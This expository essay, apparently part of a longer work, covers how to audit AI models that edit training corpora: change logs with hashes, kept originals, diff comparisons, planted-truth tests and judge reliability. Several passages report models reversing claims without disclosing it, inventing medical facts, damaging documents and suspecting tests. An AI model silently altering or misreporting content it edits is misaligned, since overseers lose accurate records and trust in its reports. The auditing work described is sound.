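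The apparatus helps only readers who can see it. The largest digital library of ancient Greek, the Thesaurus Linguae Graecae, reproduces the editors' main text without the apparatus, so its use as training data would give a model the chosen readings and none of the rejected ones.

### Labels on web pages

Some developers of training corpora also separate judging a text from changing it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens and the software used to make it. To set up a filter, a developer chooses a unit of text (such as a document or a sentence), a method of scoring it, and what to do with the units that fail. The software stores the scores in separate files from the documents, and another step applies them. A developer who finds a threshold too strict can therefore change it without scoring everything again.

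The rules can remove a lot of text. One rule, which marks paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, tagged 22.73% of the characters in the web text. Removing those paragraphs gets rid of menus and headings, but it can also remove lists of measurements, which often have no full stops either.

People who download Dolma receive only the text that Soldaini and colleagues kept, about 11 terabytes out of about 200 terabytes of raw text. They also removed individual sentences that a classifier scored as toxic, so a document can have a gap that a reader wouldn't notice. They published their tools and documented their choices, and most of the web pages are still in Common Crawl's archive. An outsider could in principle trace what was removed, but it would take a great deal of work.

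RedPajama-V2, a collection of 30 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, supplies web pages with quality scores and lets each developer choose which pages to drop. Soldaini and colleagues call it only lightly curated and note that this puts the burden of filtering on the developer. But it also helps preserve surprising truths, because low-scoring pages stay in the collection. If a score turns out to be biased against pages in a particular dialect, the next developer can ignore it.

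### A record of each change

A quality score is enough to document a decision to keep or drop a page, but if an editor model changes the page's wording, the developer needs a fuller record.

Suppose a blog post from November 2026 includes the sentence "We now know that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false." An editor model whose knowledge ends in September changes "false" to "unproven". The record might look like this:

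| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the source | 9f3c…a71e | Identifies the exact text the editor received |
| Span changed | Characters 2,114 to 2,118 | Locates the change in that text |
| Old wording | false | Allows someone to restore it |
| New wording | unproven | Shows what replaced it |
| Editor and version | Editor A, version 3.1 | Finds every change by a faulty editor |
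| Knowledge cutoff | 30 September 2026 | Finds changes that later events may have overtaken |
| Stated reason | No refutation is known | Helps a reviewer judge the change |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Shows how sure the editor was |
| Evidence consulted | None | Separates checked changes from guesses |

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that software calculates from the text. If even one letter changes, the code changes too. It works like the Masoretes' counts but is much more sensitive, since a scribe could swap two words without altering any total. It also prevents the problem with Hector's speech, because the position always refers to one exact version of the text. If Grokipedia's log had included fingerprints, readers could at least have identified the version each edit applied to, even after the mass rewrite.

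Ordinary software should fill in the span and the old and new wording by comparing the page before and after editing. The editor model can't be trusted to report its own changes. In experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes reversed a claim without mentioning it in its reasoning, and in experiments by Laban and colleagues, models damaged documents they were only supposed to rearrange. Software should also record which pages the editor opened, so that "evidence consulted" doesn't depend on the model's own account.

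The stated reason and the confidence do have to come from the model, and a developer should treat them as claims that could be wrong. The confidence in the example is 0.97 because the editor's knowledge was out of date. A developer who reviewed only low-confidence changes would miss this one, but a search for factual changes with no supporting evidence would find it.

An editor can use the same format to record a doubt without changing the text. It leaves the new wording blank and gives its reason, and the sentence stays in the corpus, much as ancient scholars marked doubtful lines of Homer with an obelos and left them in place. This seems the better default for most factual claims, since the developer can still remove the doubtful sentences later.

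### Reversing a change

Once the developer learns that the hypothesis is false, it can search the log for changes that mention the hypothesis and were made by editors whose knowledge ended before 26 October 2026. For each affected page, software takes the original text and applies all the recorded changes except the bad one. This restores the word "false" and keeps out the advertisements that the editor removed.

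If the developer hasn't kept the original pages, software can try to restore them from the edited ones by undoing each page's recorded changes, starting with the last. It then calculates the fingerprint of the result. If this matches the original page's fingerprint in the log, the software has restored the page exactly and can reapply the good changes. If it doesn't, something changed the page without leaving a record.

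Reversing a change gets harder when later changes depend on it. Suppose the editor's successor read that the hypothesis was unproven and added a sentence explaining why nobody had settled it. Restoring "false" would then make the page contradict itself. The log can record the order of the changes, but a person or a model has to decide how to resolve the contradiction.

When an editor rewrites whole pages, it is almost impossible to undo some changes and keep others. The record contains only the original page and its replacement, so the developer can restore the whole page or none of it. A program like ProX edits with small commands, so the developer can undo each change individually.

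None of this affects a model already trained on the edited text. The developer can repair the corpus for the next model or train the existing one further on the corrected pages.

### What the log would cost

Dolma, a corpus of 4.4 billion documents that takes up 11.5 terabytes, gives a realistic basis for estimating the size of the log. If an editor made an average of two changes per document and each record took 400 bytes, the log would take up about 3.5 terabytes. That is about 30% of the size of the corpus, but it would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

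| What the developer keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Two change records per document | 3.5 terabytes |
| A full copy of the text before the model edits it | 11.5 terabytes |
| All the raw text that Dolma started from | 200 terabytes |

At the same number of bytes per token, a full copy of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 38 terabytes. Storing it would be a trivial expense for a company that can afford to train on that much text.

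Writing the reasons would cost the developer more than storing them. If each reason is about 40 tokens, the editor has to write around 350 billion tokens, more than a tenth of the length of the corpus. The developer could reduce this by using short codes for routine changes, such as "advertisement" or "spelling", and requiring a sentence only when the editor alters a factual claim. If one change in fifty is factual, the written explanations fall to about 7 billion tokens. But an editor might file a factual change under "spelling", as a printer might have done when he changed Gaskell's "lion" to "loin", so a reviewer should check a sample of the routine changes too.

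### What the law requires

Disclosure laws don't require anything close to this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The template covers the main sources of data, including model-generated text. Its questions about processing mainly concern copyright and the removal of illegal content.

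A developer that used a model to rewrite millions of pages might have to disclose them as generated text. It is less clear whether a developer that used a model to correct a few words on each page would have to disclose this at all. Either way, a reader would learn little. SpacexAI's summary for Grok 4.5, for example, does not show whether a model altered a particular sentence.

California's AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court, comes a little closer. As passed in 2024, it requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and why, and whether they used synthetic data. A developer could apparently satisfy the part about modification by writing "Yes, to improve quality." The law doesn't require the old wording, the number of changes or the name of the editor model.

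Publishing a full log would expose the text that the editor removed, including personal information, copyrighted passages and anything illegal. A regulator could instead require developers to keep a log and let auditors inspect samples of it. Publishing even a few totals, such as how many factual claims an editor changed and how many of those changes were supported by evidence, would give outsiders more information than they get under either law now.

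### Who reads the log

A complete record shows what changed but not whether the change was right. If the page about the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been written in 2020, the same change from "false" to "unproven" would have been a good correction, and almost every field in the record could have been identical. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check the claim against evidence outside the record.

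The successor doesn't see the log either, because it trains on the clean text. In the earlier example, an editor removed an odd measurement from eight of the ten pages that reported it. If the successor becomes the next editor and can search the log, it can find those eight. Without the log, it will probably take the remaining two for mistakes.

The developer could also put the doubts into the training text, for example with a note after the measurement saying that an earlier editor had questioned it. The successor would then learn both the odd value and that someone doubted it. But a later editor might mistake the note for the author's own words, as scribes did with the students' notes in the Talmud. So the notes would need a format that no ordinary web page uses, and every later editor would need instructions to leave them alone.

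## Comparing the edited text with the kept original

In the fourth century CE, Theon of Alexandria prepared a new edition of the *Elements*, the geometry textbook Euclid had written more than six hundred years earlier. Theon was a good mathematician and an experienced teacher. He filled in steps, made the wording more uniform and repaired what he took for mistakes, but he kept no log of his changes. His edition replaced nearly all other Greek copies, and for centuries European scholars knew the Greek text only in his version.

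Readers knew Theon had edited Euclid's *Elements*, because many manuscripts name him in their titles. He also mentions in a commentary on Ptolemy that he added a proof about sectors of circles at the end of Book VI. But readers who had only Theon's text couldn't find his other changes, because they read like Euclid.

In 1808 the French mathematician François Peyrard was examining manuscripts that Napoleon's agents had taken from the Vatican to Paris. One ninth-century copy, Vaticanus graecus 190, didn't mention Theon in its titles, and its main text lacked the proof about sectors. Peyrard realised that it preserved a version older than Theon's. In the 1880s the Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg based his edition on this manuscript and worked out what Theon had changed.

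Some of Theon's changes were sensible. Thomas Heath, who summarised Heiberg's findings in his 1908 English translation, mentions a corollary about figures in general that follows a theorem about triangles only. Theon restricted the corollary to triangles and proved the general version after the next theorem, where it belongs. But in Book IX he dropped a corollary that the following theorem needs, apparently because a copying error had made it unintelligible to him.

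The Vatican manuscript shows some of Theon's influence, because a later reader added his proof about sectors in the margin. If a scribe had then copied the note into the text, as scribes did with notes in the Talmud, the new copy would have agreed with Theon's edition in that passage.

Even the Vatican manuscript may not have the purest text. In *The Wrong Text of Euclid* (1996), the historian Wilbur Knorr argued that Heiberg had trusted it too much. Medieval Arabic translations, and Latin ones made from them, often have shorter and rougher proofs. Knorr thought many of these proofs came from a Greek text that editors had altered less. Heiberg had rejected a similar argument in the 1880s, partly because translators abridge. If Knorr is right, comparing the Vatican manuscript with Theon's edition reveals Theon's edits but not some earlier ones that both texts share.

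To detect a smooth correction, then, scholars need a witness that doesn't descend from the corrected copy.

### Why the edited text is not enough

A developer who has lost the originals might hope to recognise a model's edits by their style. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the easier task of telling whether a model had rewritten a whole scientific abstract. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts, published between 2009 and 2018. They set their detectors to flag about 1% of human-written abstracts by mistake.

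Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company usually did well too, but caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram, a commercial detector that conferences and journals use, labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as fully human-written.

A developer usually knows which model edited the corpus and could train a detector for that model's writing. But even a perfect detector would only show that a model had written the page, and couldn't recover what the page said before.

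### The comparison, step by step

The developer should copy the corpus before any editor model works on it. The copy should contain the pages as the crawler downloaded them, because the software that extracts text from web pages also loses information. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used extraction program that ran together the country of origin, year of first flight, number built and several other figures in a table about a business jet, producing "USA200222522528 - 12". On another page, the program returned a list of trending headlines and left out the news article. A developer who kept only the extracted text would mistake these errors for the original.

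The copy becomes a held-out original when the editor can read but not alter it. The developer can put it in storage that doesn't allow overwriting, under an account the editor's software can't use, and keep the files' hashes elsewhere. These precautions make sense even with an honest editor, since a program that can write to the wrong folder will eventually do so by accident.

Next, the developer gives every document an identifier and pairs it with its edited version. The model will split or merge some documents and delete others. The audit should include each deleted document, paired with an empty text, or it will miss the deletions.

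Software then lists the names, numbers and negations in both versions, and a person or a model lists the claims. Suppose the original reads "Unlike its relatives, the compound did not dissolve at 20 °C in any of Okafor's six trials." An editor changes this to "Like its relatives, the compound dissolves at 20 °C."

| Item | Original | Edited version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Okafor | None | One lost |
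| Numbers | 20, six | 20 | One lost |
| Negations | "did not dissolve" | "dissolves" | Reversed |
| Main claim | The compound doesn't dissolve | The compound dissolves | Replaced by its opposite |

Simple software can make most of the comparisons in the first three rows. It will make some mistakes, such as reporting a lost negation when an editor changes "did not dissolve" to "was insoluble". Comparing the claims is harder, because two sentences can make the same claim with no words in common.

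The developer then counts how many items of each kind were removed, changed or added without support in the source. For each lost claim, the developer can search the edited corpus to see whether another document still contains it.

These counts include errors that the editor was right to remove, so somebody has to check a sample of the lost claims against outside evidence.

The comparison is much easier if the editor can only delete. Yu and colleagues built ReScraper to replace the usual extraction and cleaning software. It can keep a page as extracted, cut lines or phrases from it, delete it or rewrite it. Software can list exactly which words the cuts removed. Only the rewritten pages require someone to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing.

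### Invented facts in medical text

Several teams have already compared rewritten text with its source. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a French medical corpus they built at the health-technology company Doctolib. A Qwen model rewrote web documents to include more medical terms, with instructions not to invent medical facts, values or names. Another Qwen model then compared 501 rewritten documents with their sources.

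| Problem | Share of documents flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% |
| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| Changed clinical relations | 3.6% |
| At least one of these | 10.4% |

The researchers read all of the documents flagged for invented facts, about 45, and found that most did contain them. When the source had little usable content, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical narrative. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed a prescribing guideline.

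The true rates could be higher, because the researchers don't report reading the documents the judge passed. The judge also had no category for lost content, although the same rewriter had cut documents to about 58% of their original length in an earlier test. Much of the cut text was presumably filler, but the audit can't measure how much.

The 10.4% isn't an estimate for the whole corpus either, because the researchers took a third of their sample from each of three sources, and one of these, Wikipedia, supplied only 0.2% of the rewritten documents. If the rewriter made more mistakes on messy web pages than on encyclopedia articles, the whole corpus would be worse than the sample.

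### A similarity score of 0.89

Yu and colleagues checked ReScraper's rewritten pages with BERTScore, the similarity measure that RePro used in its rewards. The pages averaged 0.89, where identical texts score 1, and almost all scored above 0.80. They take this as a sign that the rewriting preserved the content.

The similarity score covers only rewritten pages. ReScraper kept 3,538 of the 4,989 test pages it processed, and the 29% it deleted have no score. Yu and colleagues showed that the deleted pages rated much lower on two quality classifiers, but those classifiers can also give a low rating to a page that contains the only report of a measurement.

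ReScraper tests older methods more strictly than its own edits. An independent model reviewed pages that common hand-written rules would discard and judged 31% to 65% of them worth keeping, depending on the rule. A similar review of ReScraper's own deletions that also checked for facts found nowhere else would be more informative than the similarity score.

### A judge that had already approved the edits

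The largest audit is in *DataOrchestra*, which describes a system that chooses a different combination of edits for each passage. *DataOrchestra* sampled 700,000 documents and used a 235-billion-parameter model to compare the passages before and after rewriting. The model judged whether all the substantive content had survived and whether the rewrite had introduced factual errors. It was instructed to count replacing an exact number or a quoted phrase with a summary as a loss.

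By this test, the system was far more faithful than RePro and ReWire. People who checked a sample agreed with the judge more than 86% of the time.

However, the model acting as judge had also helped to train the system. It had drawn up the first editing plans, checked the results and written instructions for another attempt when it found a problem. The system therefore learned from edits the judge had already approved, so the judge's good marks are weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be.

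Some of the rules the model followed during training could also harm surprising truths. It could accept additions based on "uncontroversial domain knowledge", even though a page about an exception may be right to contradict such knowledge. When it checked deletions, it was told to treat publication dates and separate author lines as noise, and to let a deletion stand when in doubt. This is reasonable for a shop's catalogue, but on a page about an odd measurement, a reader may need the author and date to find the laboratory's other papers.

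The developers tried planning the edits with a larger model, which had 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion. They think it focused too much on preserving the original structure and information, and so made more trivial edits. A small successor trained on the resulting text averaged 39.42% on their benchmarks, compared with 39.99% when the smaller model planned the edits, so they chose the smaller model. The difference is small enough that it could be partly luck, but it shows that choosing an editor by benchmark scores can lead developers to reject a more cautious one.

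### Which numbers survived

Nakajima and Mizuno also measured whether rewriting damaged their abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract. Software compared all 91,953 usable rewrites with the originals. The table shows the averages for the models with the lowest and highest results.

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
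| Similarity of meaning (maximum 1) | 0.899 (GPT-5) | 0.946 (Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5) |
| Numbers kept | 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 90.4% (Muse-Glimmer) |
| Capitalised terms kept, such as names and acronyms | 70.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 87.0% (Qwen2.5) |

The averages in the second row are too high because about a third of the original abstracts contain no numbers, and the calculation counts these as having kept all of their numbers. Without them, the averages fall to roughly 63% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86% for Muse-Glimmer.

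The software required an exact match, so it counted a change from 0.37 to 37% as a loss. But it counted a number as kept even if the rewrite attached it to a different claim. Reducing a text to bullet points is likely to lose more than tidying its sentences, so these figures probably overstate how much a light edit would remove.

Two people also read 80 of the rewrites, without knowing which model wrote them, and noted recurring changes. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. Another described a titration that the original didn't mention. Both readers noted missing details, but only one recorded missing hedges and only one recorded added or altered content. Careful readers can overlook a kind of change that nobody told them to look for.

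### What an average can hide

For all 23 models, at least half of the rewrites kept every number, so a developer who looked only at the median would miss the losses in the others.

Similarity scores are even less sensitive. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Each word of a 300-word page accounts for a three-hundredth of the average, so changing "right" to "left" might lower the score by about 0.003 if the two words had no measured similarity. In practice their similarity would be high, and the drop would be smaller. Replacing twenty words with accurate synonyms could lower the score more.

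The similarity score has the same weakness on the abstracts. Every model's rewrites averaged about 0.9 or more, while pairs of unrelated abstracts averaged 0.109. It is easy to tell from the score whether a rewrite is about the right experiment, but the score can stay high even when a quarter of the numbers are missing.

A judge's average rating can also be falsely reassuring. Before Huang and colleagues chose their rewriter, a different judge gave it an average of 4.71 out of 5 for factuality, but in the later audit, 9% of its documents were flagged for invented facts.

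### Sampling where the editor was most surprised

Random sampling finds few surprising truths if they are rare. If one statement in 10,000 is a surprising truth, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer would have to check a million statements to find about a hundred.

To narrow the search, the developer can rank the original statements by the prior probability the editor assigns them and sample most heavily from the least probable ones.

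Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements, including 10,000 surprising truths. A perfect ranking would put all of these truths near the bottom, while a rough one might put 6,000 of them in the lowest 1%, or one million statements.

| Sample of 10,000 statements | Surprising truths expected |
|---|---|
| From the whole corpus | 1 |
| From the 1% with the lowest priors | 60 |

If the editor has removed 30 of the 60, the developer can estimate that it loses about half of the surprising truths in that group, give or take 13 percentage points. The developer could learn almost nothing about that rate from a random sample containing only one surprising truth.

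The developer should still sample some statements from the other 99%, because the ranking will miss some surprising truths. The two samples need different weights. Each statement sampled from the lowest 1% represents 100 in the corpus. If the developer checks 5,000 of the others, each represents 19,800, so finding one more loss among them would change the overall estimate a great deal.

To rank the statements, the developer could ask the editor how likely each claim is before showing it the page. If the editor has replaced some words, the developer can also compare its probabilities for the old and new wording, much as Logion compared a suspicious Greek word with its most likely neighbour. The developer should start with the changes that raised the probability most. Many will be good corrections, but any trivialisations should be among them.

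Another model would assign low probabilities to different statements, so the developer needs to keep a copy of the editing model as well as the original text. Soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their test, Pangram retired the version they used, so nobody outside the company can repeat that measurement.

At the Psellus specialist's pace, checking whether 10,000 statements are true would still take 1,000 hours. The developer can reduce this by checking only the statements that the editor removed or changed, which is enough to find lost truths but not to calculate what share of the true statements survived.

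### Judges that share the editor's beliefs

Most audits use a model as the judge because people can't read enough pairs. But a judge with the same prior as the editor may count the loss of a true claim as a correction. Huang and colleagues used one Qwen model to judge another, and DataOrchestra's judge, planner and rewriter were all Qwen models. Judges can also favour familiar facts, as the experiment with Czech and Slovak data showed.

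The developer can reduce this problem by asking the judge whether the two passages make the same claim about the compound, rather than whether the compound dissolves. The developer can also present the passages in random order without saying which is the original, so that the judge doesn't know which one is the edit and can't treat it more leniently.

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, and these can greatly inflate the estimated loss rate when real losses are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages have lost a claim, and the judge is right 86% of the time about both damaged and undamaged passages. It will catch 172 of the losses and wrongly flag 1,372 undamaged passages. The developer would report a loss rate of about 15%, when the true rate is 2%. To correct the estimate, people have to check some of the passages that the judge flagged and some that it passed.

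### When the majority is wrong

A vote among several judges can fail on surprising statements in particular, even though it seems safer than relying on one judge. Brumfield (2021), who develops software for volunteers transcribing historical documents, describes this problem in *Textual Corruption is How Our Brains Work*. In some projects, several people independently type the same page and the software compares the results. Brumfield suspects that if one person correctly enters an obscure term and two others enter the same easier but wrong one, the harder reading is "out-voted".

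He doesn't give an actual case of this. But in one collection, he has often seen volunteers who don't know tobacco-farming terms misread them, sometimes without marking the word as doubtful.

Adding volunteers to the vote can make the result worse, for example when each one independently has a 60% chance of writing the same wrong word and otherwise writes the right one.

| Number of volunteers | Chance that the majority is wrong |
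|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Voting works well when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. This may not hold for surprising truths, and models trained on similar text also tend to make the same mistakes.

An auditor can investigate whenever any judge objects, rather than only when a majority does. If five independent judges each have a 20% chance of noticing a claim lost in editing, there is a 67% chance that at least one notices it but only a 6% chance that a majority does.

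This means reading more false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a similar trade-off with their detectors of rewritten abstracts. They ran 23 detectors together, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and counted an abstract as rewritten if any detector flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 models wrongly flagged 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

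Brumfield suggests comparing an expert's transcript with one from a reader who has very different expectations, then having an expert review the differences. He thinks handwriting-recognition software might serve as the second reader, though he isn't sure its errors would differ from a person's.

For a training corpus, the second reader could be a program that counts the numbers in both versions. It doesn't use any knowledge of chemistry, so it will flag a missing "six" however implausible the six trials were. It can't detect a claim that was reversed without changing any numbers, but it can show a person many of the pages where something is missing.

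### How safe the originals are

Developers who didn't keep their own copies have to rely on public archives. The most important for language models is Common Crawl, which publishes the pages it has downloaded and the text extracted from them. An auditor needs a record that nobody can quietly alter, and Common Crawl's old files are fairly secure against such changes. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that articles remained in the archive after publishers had asked for their removal, and Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told the magazine that the archive's file format was meant to be immutable.

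Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web, however, and website owners can opt out of its crawls. More of them have been doing so to keep AI companies from using their work. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. These restrictions leave gaps in later collections but don't affect pages already archived.

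The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which lets people look up old versions of web pages, faces similar restrictions. Reddit began blocking it from most Reddit pages in August 2025, saying that AI companies had taken posts from the archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported that *The New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and that *The Guardian* had limited its access, also because of concerns about AI companies. Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers.

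Archives can also fail for ordinary reasons. Nieman Lab had earlier counted the Wayback Machine's copies of 100 news sites' homepages. It found 87% fewer copies from mid-May to October 2025 than from the first months of the year. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, blamed a breakdown in some of its archiving projects.

A public archive's copy of a page may also be from a different day than the copy the editor worked on. If a number differs, an auditor can't tell whether the editor or the website changed it. A developer's own copy avoids this problem, so public archives are better used as a backup and as a way for outsiders to check the developer's account.

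A model may also have already edited recent originals. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, and at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published that year. They avoided this by using abstracts from 2018 and earlier, but a developer who needs current text can't. Comparing an edited 2026 web page with the untouched copy will show the developer what its own editor changed, but not what a model changed before the page was published.

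## Testing with planted truths and with trained successors

Comparing the edited text with the original shows which claims an editor removed, but someone still has to check which were true. Auditors can do this in advance by verifying statements they expect the editor to doubt. They then insert these statements into ordinary pages, run the editor as usual, and count how many survive.

### Why true plants need false partners

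Suppose a chemist has an unpublished measurement showing that one compound doesn't dissolve, although related compounds do. The auditors add this result to a page about the compound. They also plant a matching false claim by writing, on the page of a related compound that does dissolve, that it doesn't. An editor that judges each compound by its relatives should consider both claims equally improbable. The auditors can check this by asking beforehand what probability it assigns to each.

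With only true plants, an editor that keeps everything would get a perfect score. With only false ones, an editor that deletes every odd claim would. Testing three imaginary editors on 300 pairs shows the difference:

| Editor | True plants kept | False plants kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 300 | 300 |
| Deletes whatever it finds improbable | 0 | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence | 285 | 60 |

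Psychologists use the same design to study how people judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a review of such experiments, separates discernment (rating true news as more accurate than false news) from a general bias towards scepticism. In survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. If the surveys had shown people only false headlines, this added scepticism would have looked like a success.

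An editor that can't look anything up can't distinguish a true planted claim from a false one if the two have equal priors and their pages offer equal evidence. The auditors should therefore give each planted claim the kind of support that such claims have on real pages, where true claims are often better supported. They should also run the test on a copy of the corpus so that the successor doesn't learn any falsehoods the editor lets through.

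### What 300 survivors prove

Suppose the editor keeps all 300 true plants. If its real loss rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no losses would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or 0.99%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

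| True plants, all kept | Loss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 plants, dividing 3 by the number of plants (the rule of three) gives nearly the same answer. If the editor loses one plant out of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the planted truths are independent. If the auditors write ten versions of each of 30 facts, and the editor makes the same decision about every version of a fact, they have run only 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5%. The plants also have to resemble the truths at risk, because an editor that keeps 300 well-documented physics results may still delete a sailor's report of where the sun stood.

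The editor mustn't recognise the plants as a test either. In experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, where the documents all had the same official tone, Claude Sonnet sometimes suspected a test. Auditors can reduce the risk by putting one plant on a page and matching the page's style, but they can't rule out that the editor suspected something.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical researchers, explains the rule of three and warns that finding no side effects doesn't mean a drug has none. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to tests with planted truths, because an editor can keep a planted statement but change its meaning.

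### A judge that overlooks the change

If the editor has rewritten the whole page, searching for the exact sentence won't work, so the auditors may use a model to decide whether each plant has survived. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are by changing one qualifier in each of 80 passages. In one passage, "roughly" 1.5% water in a mineral sample became "exactly" 1.5%.

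Four models judged whether each altered passage had the same meaning as its source. In a second condition, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. In a third, the judges saw the same reworded passages with a checklist covering qualifications, negations, frequency and similar details. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the altered passages.

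| Judge | One word changed | Rest of passage reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Sometimes the judge saw the change and approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", then accepted the reworded version, calling the difference a "minor" shift.

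The checklist made a large difference, but it may make judges too strict. Kaliutau checked for this with passages that differed from the source only in a heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77. He didn't try faithful paraphrases of whole passages. Auditors who use a model to count surviving plants should therefore give it some pages where they know the plant has changed and some where they know a good paraphrase has preserved it. They could also choose plants with an unusual name or number, which ordinary software can find.

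### Claims that turned out to be right

Instead of inventing pages, auditors can give an editor with an old knowledge cutoff real documents whose odd claims researchers later confirmed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would be an obvious case for an editor whose knowledge ends in September 2026. But picking famous surprises is a bad way to build a test, because the auditors would be choosing claims they already know were confirmed, and an editor that believed every claim would get a perfect score.

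To avoid hindsight, researchers can choose a rule for selecting claims before looking at any outcomes. For example, they might take every paper posted in October 2026 that announced a solution to an open mathematical problem. They record the editor's prior for each claim, save the page as it stood at the time, and make no further changes to the list. The editor works on the saved pages without web access. Later, experts sort the claims into confirmed, refuted and unresolved, without seeing what the editor did.

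Under this rule, OpenAI's solutions to 372 problems would be on the list, so most of the confirmed claims might come from one company. An editor could then score well by accepting every claim from OpenAI and rejecting all others. The auditors should report results separately for each source, or limit how many claims any one source can contribute.

Suppose a different list has 400 claims, and after two years experts have confirmed 30, refuted 90 and left 280 unresolved. The editor kept 24 of the confirmed claims and 40 of the refuted ones, so it does better than chance. But it lost 6 of the 30 truths, and with so few cases the real loss rate could be from about 8% to 39%.

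The unresolved claims are a more serious problem, because researchers tend to check claims that seem important and are easy to test. An odd measurement from a laboratory that no longer exists will probably stay unresolved. Delay is also a problem, because by the time experts settle the claims, the developer may have replaced the editor with a model whose training text includes the answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

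The experts' verdicts can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. Contributors had typically solved the problem in research notes or redone a recent paper's calculation with some parameters changed. Most of the problems would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints, solved 49.

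GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first. The researchers reviewed the answers they had marked wrong, consulted the specialists, and found subtle errors in several of the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every such case. The researchers also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable. If they had trusted the answer key, they would have treated correct but unexpected answers as mistakes, as an overconfident editor does.

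Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions from six existing tests. On the three tests drawn from public exercises, they reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. The model was actually wrong on four. In the others, the question or the official answer was defective, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the software rejected it because the key had the equivalent expression √6*P*/18.

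GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the reviewers excluded flawed questions and kept 116 of 202.

When an editor removes a planted truth, auditors should check whether the claim was actually true. They should also recheck a random sample of the planted claims that the editor was scored as handling correctly, because correcting only the failures can only raise its score.

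### Two successors, one difference

Neither method shows what the next model learns. If an editor removes an odd measurement from eight of ten pages, the successor might still learn it from the other two. To find out, a developer can train one small model on the edited text and another on the original. The two models should have the same design, start from the same random numbers and read the documents in the same order, so that the editing is the only intended difference. Since random variation in training also affects the results, the developer should train several such pairs, each with different starting numbers.

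The developer can find test questions by comparing the original and edited texts to see which claims the editor removed or altered. The developer should also ask the models about rare claims the editor left alone. If the models do equally well on the untouched claims but differ on the removed or altered ones, the editing is the likely cause.

The developer should compare the models' written answers and also the probabilities the models assign to the old and new wording. Badhe and colleagues point out that common text-generation settings discard the least likely words, so a model may have learned a rare fact and still never output it.

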